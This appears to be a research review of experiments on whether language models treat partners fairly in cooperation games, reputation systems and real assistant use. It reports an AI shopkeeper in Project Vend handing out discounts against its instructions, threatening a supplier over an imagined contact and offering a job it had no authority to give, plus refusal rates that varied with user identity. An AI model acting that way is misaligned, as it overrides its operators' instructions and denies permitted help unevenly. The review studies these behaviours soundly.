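Gemini 3 Pro distinguished between cooperative and uncooperative partners for nine rounds, then defected against all of them in the last round, when people in such games typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. We would expect this pattern from the strategic route. Gemini may have calculated that cooperating would no longer benefit it, or learned from texts on game theory that players defect at the end. In either case, its earlier generosity to cooperative partners is poor evidence that it valued fairness to them.

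Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as much in round 10, the last round, as in round 9, so the hope of later favours does not explain its last-round choices. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for it, something it pursues for its own sake. Even then, Opus may have cooperated in the last round only with partners who had treated it well, which would be conditional fairness, or it may have cooperated regardless of how partners had treated it.

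Affonso's last-round figures combine all partners, so they cannot settle this. Opus usually cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after a partner defected. At those rates, it would have cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round 10 if 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round 9. That 59 percent is quite plausible, since about 72 percent of partners' moves across the whole game were cooperative and cooperation declined over time. Splitting the last-round choices by the partner's previous move would test the idea directly.

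A model might also cooperate in the last round because it doesn't work out what the last round means. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a model with 32 billion parameters that contributed more when a game had no fixed end, so it responded to the game's length. But when the prompt said that a round was the last, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may likewise not have applied this reasoning. But defecting in the last round takes very little reasoning, because the player only has to notice that no round follows.

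The test also depends on telling the model when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time over 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper treated this as contradicting the theoretical prediction that players who know which round is last will always defect. The second version corrected the claim, because nobody had told the models how many rounds there would be.

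In other experiments, cooperation collapsed near the end of the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports this in ten-round games between three agents. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity. A higher number raised an agent's own profit at the other's expense, and they did best jointly when each chose 3.75. When the researchers made one agent jump to 5.625, the other retaliated with 5.0, then returned to 3.75 after the first "apologised" by dropping to 2.5. But in the final round, with no future cooperation to protect, an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to the other's 4.5.

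### Responding to the partner or repeating oneself

The two rates can also mislead when a model mostly repeats its own last move. Suppose a model ignores its partner, cooperating throughout half of its ten-round games and defecting throughout the other half. A partner that plays tit-for-tat will cooperate throughout the cooperative games, and in each of the others it will cooperate once and then defect nine times. Across one game of each kind, the model cooperates in nine of the ten rounds that follow cooperation by the partner, and in none of the eight that follow a defection. Its rates are 0.9 and 0, which look like strict reciprocity even though it ignores its partner.

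Researchers can avoid this mistake by taking the model's own last move into account. Let *p*(CD) be its cooperation rate after it cooperated and the partner defected, and so on for the other three combinations. Then

reciprocity = ½[*p*(CC) + *p*(DC) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DD)]

persistence = ½[*p*(CC) + *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) − *p*(DD)].

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared how much five models' moves depended on the partner's last move (reciprocity) and on the model's own last move (persistence). Persistence was larger than reciprocity in every model, though only modestly so for Claude. Reciprocity was positive for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but negative for Qwen. Most of these models responded to the partner, but less than their simple cooperation rates might suggest.

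Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round of Affonso's experiment but not in every later round, so habit alone cannot explain its results. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) provides further evidence against habit alone. Models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 established strategies. In separate tests, the opponent's strategy changed during the game, and the models adjusted within a few rounds.

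How much of the history a model sees can also affect whether it cooperates. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), which tested models that are now old, Llama 2 settled into defecting after 5 to 10 rounds. When it saw the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after the 50th round. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers suspect that Llama 2 struggled to use long prompts and fell back on a preference for positive options. Apparent forgiveness late in a long game may therefore be a failure to keep track of what the partner did.

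### Partners who stay and partners who change

People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. In the human experiment used for comparison in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. A fixed partner can earn trust and repay favours, so either the belief route or the strategic route could explain the difference.

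Gao and Raffo gave five small open models the same payoffs over 100 rounds. They presented the game as a choice between blue and yellow, and told the models to act like a human decision-maker and maximise their points. Qwen cooperated in every round, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent when partners changed, and Falcon's stayed above 87 percent. Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent, and Llama's also rose.

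Gao and Raffo conclude that several of the models tend strongly to cooperate by default. That is probably right, but it does not mean that these models would tolerate an untrustworthy partner. Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, which is what a player gets when both sides cooperate every time. Because its partner never defected, the experiment can't be used to estimate Qwen's *p*(D), which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

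The condition with changing partners also differed in that the models saw no history of a particular opponent and the opponent had no memory. Phi scored only 177 points with its fixed partner, so its record was full of defections. Phi may have cooperated more with changing partners simply because it no longer saw such a record. To isolate the effect of keeping a partner, researchers would need to show the models equally good or bad histories in both conditions.

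### Reacting by the right amount

A model can respond to a partner's conduct in the right direction and still treat the partner badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this with 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. The rules specify every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost over the rest of the task. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, making all three choices correctly in 96.9 percent of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did worst, at 56.5 percent.

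Another test used 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how the situation worked. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but they chose the best action in both histories in only 31, 35 and 34 pairs respectively.

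In one example, the models had to choose a contract. The best choice was to keep the basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to one that rewarded performance after the partner failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after success and a costlier guaranteed contract after failure. They distinguished between good and bad partners but protected themselves too much against both, a mistake that would not show up in a test of only whether they treated the two differently.

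The models showed the same caution when deciding whether to test the partner. In 32 scenarios a test cost more than it was worth, but Sonnet bought one in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would lower later costs by only 0.046.

Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more at first but revealed how reliable the partner was. Sol made that choice every time, Sonnet once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. In a route-planning task, for instance, reserving two advisers' routes cost slightly less at first than relying on one adviser. But if the trip succeeded, the model would not know whose route had worked, and the expected total cost of reserving both was 9.282, compared with 8.681 for relying on one. A model that always hedges this way gives a reliable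 partner little chance to show that it is reliable.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have inferred. The model then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Some of its errors therefore come from how it turns beliefs into choices. The experiment tests trust rather than fairness. A completely selfish model could get a perfect score, because the correct answer is the one that minimises the task's costs, regardless of what the partner deserves.

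### Groups and reasoning models

In group games, some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have taken advantage of the others' contributions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round. The agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The four models without extended reasoning contributed averages of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, while OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3.

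The smallest contributor, o1-mini, gave five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. In one explanation, it noted that others had been contributing around 10 tokens and concluded that it would earn most by giving nothing. A conditional cooperator would have given something in return. However, the researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could reward or punish a particular partner. They also ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once each.

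These results compare different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Affonso tested two models with and without extended reasoning and found that their cooperation and responsiveness barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 percent without, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with reasoning and 28.5 percent without. Reasoning may make some models more selfish, but it doesn't always do so.

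The choice of game seems to matter a lot. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, giving 18.7 of its 20 tokens, but it cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time in Affonso's games. A general willingness to cooperate could not explain both results. The option to reward and punish may explain some of the difference.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) used the strategy method in *Same Method, Different Task* to study how agents respond to a group. Four agents shared a stock of materials and decided how much to withdraw in each of eight periods. Afterwards, each agent stated how much it would withdraw at each of ten possible averages of the others' withdrawals. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro.

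A conditional cooperator in the Zurich public goods game gives more when others give more. Here the agents take from the stock instead of contributing to it, so a conditional cooperator would take less when others take less. Most agents instead took less when others took more. In the condition where withdrawals had no lasting effect on the agent, 92 percent of Claude agents, 95 percent of Nova agents and all Llama agents did this.

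Downes and colleagues treat holding back when others take too much as the counterpart of conditional cooperation, because an agent that does this is protecting the shared stock. Such an agent is cooperative, but instead of matching its partners' behaviour, it takes less when they are greedy and more when they are restrained. It may be trying to keep the total at a safe level without forming any opinion of its partners. Comparing these agents with the 50 percent of people in Zurich who were conditional cooperators is therefore misleading.

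When agents had to withdraw enough to keep a personal reserve above zero, the share of Nova agents that compensated for others fell to 51 percent, and 27 percent matched them instead. Claude and Llama agents kept compensating. But Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their game contained no real dilemma. The program granted every request in full, and no agent's withdrawals could affect another's result. The models were responding to a story about sharing, and they may have answered differently if greedy partners could have reduced their results.

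## Experiments in which the partner has a reputation

When a model learns how a partner treated other players, and never meets that partner again, it cannot be returning a favour or retaliating. If it still gives more to some partners than to others, it may be following a rule about what they deserve. It may also be protecting its own reputation, because other players will learn what it did.

### When a refusal to help is justified

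The simplest way to judge a partner is image scoring, in which donors help anyone with a high enough score on Nowak and Sigmund's public measure of help given and refused. A donor who refuses saves the cost *c* but later loses the benefit *b* if the next player knows about the refusal. Free riders therefore cannot take over as long as *qb* exceeds *c*, where *q* is the probability that donors know a recipient's score (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, donors need to know the score more than a third of the time.

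Image scoring is flawed because it penalizes players who refuse to help cheats. For example, Carl has refused to help several honest people and has a score of −3. Ana and Ben both have a score of 0, and they help anyone with a score of 0 or more. Ben meets Carl and refuses to help him, so Ben's score falls to −1. Ana then meets Ben, sees his score and refuses to help him, so her score falls to −1 as well. If Ben had helped Carl, his score would have risen to 1 and Ana would have helped him. Players therefore do better by helping everyone, including cheats, and once most players do that, cheating becomes advantageous again.

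Under a standing rule, it also matters whom the donor refused. Carl is in bad standing, so Ben's refusal is justified. Ben stays in good standing, and Ana helps him. Ben would have lost his good standing only by refusing someone who was in good standing, like Ana. To apply this rule, Ana has to know that Ben refused Carl and what Carl had done before. According to Vallinder and Hughes, theorists have found eight types of rule that keep cooperation stable when reputations are simply good or bad, and all eight allow justified refusals. Lin and colleagues note that rules using more information than the donor's action and the recipient's standing add very little cooperation.

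A model that gives less to a cheat is therefore behaving badly under image scoring but well under a standing rule. Researchers can find out which rule a model applies by asking it to judge Ben.

### How models judge people who refuse to help

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports an experiment with 21 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each prompt introduced a donor and a recipient, stated the model's earlier opinion of the recipient as good or bad, and described whether the donor helped. The model then had to call the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five phrasings with different names, situations, reputations and actions to produce 43,200 prompts, split equally among four cases: helping a good recipient, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one.

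All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a recipient with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing one. They disagreed about recipients with bad reputations. The table shows four rules from the theory of indirect reciprocity, which differ only in how they judge a donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation. The last column comes from a simulation described below.

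| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Models near the rule | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | GPT-4o | 0.75 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. They approved of helping a bad recipient but differed in how often they excused refusing to help one. Newer and larger versions usually excused it more often. Models from the same developer sometimes differed greatly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

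Some models also applied their rule much more consistently than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave similar verdicts whatever the names and circumstances, while the verdicts of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a lot with names, phrasing and context. In nearly all the models, the people's gender and apparent cultural background affected the verdicts somewhat, and the situation affected them more. It is sensible for a rule about helping to consider how badly the recipient needs help, but the recipient's name should not matter. Llama 3.3 70B therefore follows a recognisable rule on average, but a person it judges could not rely on that rule being applied to them.

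The researchers then simulated 100 people who all accept one model's verdicts. Each person always helps, never helps or helps only people with a good reputation, and people tend to copy whoever earns more. A recipient gains five times what the donor gives up. The table gives the share of encounters in which the donor helps. Shunning does worst because a donor who meets someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Most models' rules led to cooperation in 50 to 75 percent of encounters. GPT-4o's rule is close to simple standing but led to less cooperation than that would suggest, because it sometimes approved of donors who had refused to help people with good reputations.

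These figures apply when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. When people formed private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had produced the most cooperation of any model's rule, produced almost none. Suppose Ana thinks Carl is bad and a neighbour thinks he is good. Under stern judging, if Ben refuses to help Carl, Ana will think Ben is good and the neighbour will think he is bad, so they will disagree about two people. Under image scoring, both will think Ben is bad. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation whether opinions were shared or private.

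The researchers also told several models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All of these models moved towards image scoring and condemned refusals more often, even refusals to help a bad recipient. When reputations are shared, the simulation predicts less cooperation from this approach than from simple standing. The models seem to associate cooperation with approving of help and disapproving of refusals, without considering what happens to a population that punishes people for refusing to help cheats.

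### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes had models make the donations themselves. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, taking turns to give and receive. The experimenters doubled every gift, and no agent met the same partner twice. The donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had last given away, what share the agent who got that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

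If every donor gave everything, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average. Of the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably increased its average over the generations. GPT-4o's average fell in all five runs, while Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed. Claude's cooperation grew in three of its five runs. First-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in those runs, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of early generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish this.

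The strategies show what the agents did with a partner's record. One tenth-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 6 percent, and one Claude agent 62 percent. After that, apart from some limits and small adjustments, the Claude agent gave 19 percent plus a weighted average of three earlier gifts: 76 percent of the weight went to the recipient's own last gift, 19 percent to that of the recipient's partner and 5 percent to the one before. If the recipient had given 30 percent and the other two had given 80, the Claude agent would give

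0.76 × 30 + 0.19 × 80 + 0.05 × 80 + 19 = 61 percent.

If the recipient's partner had given only 10 percent, the agent would give the recipient about 48 percent. A standing rule would treat the recipient more leniently in this case, because giving little to a stingy partner is easier to excuse. The agent had the information to recognise a justified refusal, but it gave the recipient less because the partner had been stingy.

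When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last gift, Claude's cooperation grew less than it did with a longer record, and Gemini's no longer grew. They suggest the longer record may have let donors use more complex rules, or may simply have shown them how generous the population was. The Claude agent's formula fits the second explanation better.

The models also differed when agents could spend resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Claude agents became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent and became much poorer. These models are now old, and the experiment is mainly of historical interest as an early sign that models given the same records can come to use them very differently.

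### Gossip among selfish agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the automatic record with gossip. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The researchers prompted the agents to pursue their own long-term payoff, and no pair met twice. The table shows how often eight models helped in a game with no fixed end.

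| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models, and these behaved much as a selfish player would. A player who helps gives up *c* now and preserves a reputation that can bring *b* in the next round, so helping can be worthwhile if the weight on the next round is at least *c*/*b*. When the researchers gave future payoffs more weight, the models generally helped more. When the agents knew how many rounds the game would last, the reasoning models mostly stopped helping even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept helping.

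The agents did treat partners differently. As reports accumulated about an agent that always refused to help, the others helped it less and less. Zhu and colleagues also introduced two attackers who never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. The agents got more from the messages than a count of good and bad deeds. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not explain which was good, cooperation fell sharply.

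This kind of gossip makes justified refusals hard to recognise, because the only witness to a refusal is the refused player. If Ben refuses Carl, Carl writes the report, and Ana can tell that the refusal was justified only if she also looks up what others have written about Carl. Researchers could test whether agents do this by comparing how they treat donors criticised by a known cheat with how they treat donors criticised by an honest player.

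### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at once, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise, the player who picked the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Each player wants to go just below the other, which leads both down to 2.

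In single encounters, the recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time, and about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game. But every prompt told the agents to maximise their own points, which required defecting. The result therefore shows that the models followed the instruction, and is weak evidence about how fair they would be without it.

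Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways:

- Under repetition, the agents kept the same partner for many rounds.
- Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn.
- Under mediation, they could hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depended on who else had done so.
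- Under contracts, they could agree on payments between players that depended on what each one did.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The average column is from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for each game are the payoffs they report, converted to the same scale.

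| | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
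| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Reputation helped a good deal in the trust game but not at all in the traveller's dilemma. In theory, all four changes can sustain full cooperation, but a contract can make cooperation worthwhile immediately, while a good reputation is valuable only if strangers will reward it. GPT-5.2 classified the agents' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players in 58 percent of decisions under reputation, more than under any other change.

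The agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Agents that do this regardless of whom the partner defected against are using something like image scoring, so one defection can set off a series of others. The agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Partners lacked a record only in the first round, so this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation over time.

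The agents cooperated less on average when they had the fuller record, which a standing rule needs. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information did more harm than good, and they cite evidence that people also tend to use simple rules that ignore it. Their additional tests with the prisoner's dilemma make this conclusion less certain. Across five combinations of record length and chance of another round, the fuller record did somewhat better in two, somewhat worse in two and about the same in one.

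### Fairness or concern for one's own reputation

The main objection to the donor, gossip and CoopEval experiments is that the researchers told the agents to maximise their own payoff. Such an agent may favour reputable partners for strategic reasons, without caring how anyone is treated. Suppose helping costs 1 and a good reputation is worth 2.40 to the donor later. The table shows what a selfish donor gains from each choice, depending on how the other players judge that choice.

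| Other players use | Help a good partner | Refuse a good partner | Help a bad partner | Refuse a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 | 2.40 |

The selfish donor helps everyone when the other players use image scoring, but when they use simple standing, it helps good partners and refuses bad ones, just as a conditionally fair donor would. How it treats partners depends on how others will judge it, so its behavior isn't evidence of what it thinks a partner deserves.

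Strategy doesn't explain everything these agents did. A strategic player should care more about its reputation when the game is likely to last, but in the CoopEval prisoner's dilemma with partners' records, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent. GPT-4o mini helped in 36 percent of rounds without gossip, when helping could not improve its reputation. But it knew nothing about how its partners had treated others in those rounds, so this was either general generosity or a failure to see that helping wouldn't benefit it.

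The experiment in which 21 models judged donors avoids the objection, because the models were observers with no payoff and no reputation to protect. Its weakness is that the models gave up nothing by judging, so their verdicts may not match what they would do as donors. For example, a model that condemns Ben for refusing Carl might also refuse Carl if it were the donor.

An experiment could test for fairness more directly by giving a model money to divide in secret between itself and other players, with no instruction to maximise anything and no later rounds. The other players would all have refused to help equally often, but some would have refused only cheats and others only honest players. A selfish model would give them nothing, and a model that judged by image scoring would treat them all alike. If the model gave more to those who had refused only cheats, across different names and phrasings,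 it would be following a standing rule at its own expense.

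## Observations of assistants in use and surveys of what people expect

In ordinary use, AI assistants rarely divide a sum of money, but they do decide how much help or information to give, and an agent that runs a shop decides who gets a discount. Assistants treat people differently in all these ways, but the differences seldom clearly depend on how trustworthy the person is. They respond more to what the person asks for, what views the person seems to hold and, in one trial, how hard the person pushes.

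### What users value and how Claude responds

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expresses in real conversations. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers relied more on interpretation than on facts. All the conversations were with Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old.

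To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and label the values in them. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to guide Claude's response, even if Claude never mentioned it. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The researchers counted users' values only when users stated them outright.

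The analysis identified 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations and "transparency" in 17.4 percent, and both were among the values that varied least with the task or with what the user valued. Many rarer values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial historical events.

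The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When users expressed "authenticity", Claude often did too, but it tended to answer "deception" with "honesty" and "harm prevention". It supported the user's values in about 43 percent of the conversations and resisted them in 5.4 percent. It resisted strongly in 3.0 percent, most typically when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism".

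A model that refuses deceptive users more often may be giving dishonest people less help, or it may be judging only the request. Users who valued deception were mostly trying to get around Claude's safeguards to obtain harmful or unethical content. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of requests about hacking and 1 percent of all others, whoever is asking. If 80 percent of deceptive users' requests are about hacking, it refuses 16.2 percent of their requests. If only 2 percent of other users' requests are about hacking, it refuses about 1.4 percent of theirs. The gap of nearly 15 points comes entirely from what the users ask for. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by giving every partner the same request, but real users choose their own.

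Refusing a request also differs from keeping money in a dictator game. Refusing to help with a burglary protects the householder, which is a reason to refuse regardless of how fairly the model treats the user. A model would give better evidence of conditional fairness if it put less effort into a harmless request, such as planning a birthday party, after the user had admitted to cheating customers.

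*Values in the Wild* reports which values and contexts appear together more often than chance would predict, but its statistics don't show how large the differences are. Suppose a value appears in 2 percent of 300,000 conversations and a task in 1 percent. By chance, they would appear together in 60 conversations. If they appeared together in 100, the result would be about 5.2 standard deviations above chance, past the paper's threshold of 4.33, but the value would appear in only 3.3 percent of the conversations about that task.

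The labels seem fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with the labels for Claude's values 98.8 percent of the time, and with the judgements of whether Claude supported or resisted the user 90 percent of the time. But Huang and colleagues point out that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own answers. A label may also describe the text a user requested more than it describes Claude, as when Claude writes a prayer on request and the label is "religious devotion".

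Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, a follow-up from July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages. It places each conversation on four scales, one of which runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution (guarding against risk and harm). On average, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic.

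Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so these differences are harder to attribute to what people asked for. But they are small compared with the variation between conversations, and The Decoder notes that the four scales capture only about 15 percent of the variation left after those controls. A user's language is not evidence of honesty, so a rule about trustworthy partners would not explain why Claude is more cautious in some languages. Anthropic suggests that uneven training data or different conversational norms might explain it. It leaves the effects of a user's age, profession or region to later research.

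### Refusals and the user's identity

Other researchers have varied the user's identity while keeping the request the same. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) first gave GPT-3.5 a short biography of an invented user, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. They made more than 225,000 requests. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 refused political requests, such as arguing for or against gun control.

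| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal-leaning | 68% | 40% |

Distrust explains these figures poorly, despite the paper's title. A model that distrusted conservatives would refuse them more often whatever they asked for, but averaged over the two kinds of request, GPT-3.5 refused conservatives 56 percent of the time and liberals 58 percent. Users' politics also made no significant difference when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, where trust should matter most. Li and colleagues call the pattern sycophancy because the model was more likely to argue for positions the user already seemed to hold.

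GPT-3.5 refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when they came from women than from men, from Asian-Americans than from other ethnic groups, and from younger users than from older ones. Some extra caution with a 13-year-old is easy to defend, but the other differences are not. They may also be partly accidental, because just five biographies represented each identity, and refusal rates for these requests differed significantly between two sets of biographies written for the same ethnic group.

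GPT-3.5's refusals varied even with a user's favourite football team. The more conservative a team's real fans are, the more its refusals to users who supported that team resembled its refusals to conservative users, with a correlation of 0.42. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often across all kinds of request. GPT-3.5 may have been following a rule of guessing users' politics from whatever they revealed, but that rule has nothing to do with whether users can be trusted.

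*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, suggests that such effects have shrunk in some newer models. It tested 16 small and medium-sized open models on three harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. The prompts told the models to take on one of 15 identities, so the identity belonged to the model's character and not to the user. In the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36 percent of the time, Llama 3 8B 23.45 percent and Llama 3.2 3B 0.10 percent. In Google's models the refusal rate rose, from 0.19 percent for Gemma 7B to 13.18 percent for the newer Gemma 2 9B.

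The models refused most often when playing a Black person (14.67 percent on average) or a white person (12.34 percent), and least often when playing an able-bodied person (4.24 percent). Since the rates for Black and white characters were both high, the mention of race itself probably triggered many of the refusals. The prompts included no partner to distrust, so a group label can change how much a model helps without the model judging the person it is helping. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of identity, because the choice of model and task mattered more.

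*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates who the user is from what the user thinks, which a biography can mix together. Users revealed their identity, their opinion, both or neither. To adapt to an identity alone, a model has to rely on a stereotype of what such a person believes. When users revealed both, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. This suggests that identity and opinion give the model some of the same information about which answer the user would like. The experiment measured the political slant of the answers, so it does not show whether some users got less help.

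### A shopkeeper that trusted too easily

The models that changed loans and donations based on a person's age or religion were dealing with imaginary people, but in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 served real customers. It ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It was told to make a profit, but employees talked it into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. After one employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff, Claude announced that it would stop using discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

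Claude's discounts were generous in a way, but they favoured customers who asked for them. A customer who haggled got a better deal than one who accepted the listed price, so the shop rewarded persistence rather than honesty. Claude also gave the discounts at the shop's expense and against its instructions, which makes them weak evidence of fairness.

Claude once trusted a partner too little. It imagined a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, the company that supplied the shop. When a real employee of the company correctly said that no such person existed, Claude became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. This single confused episode is weak evidence of how Claude usually judged people.

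In the follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's boss. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. However, the boss refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The boss ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

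The newer shopkeeper still believed unproven claims. During a vote on the boss's name, an employee said that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. The shopkeeper accepted this without evidence and ended up announcing that a staff member had been elected CEO. When someone else reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that person a job it had no authority to offer, as a security officer at $10 an hour.

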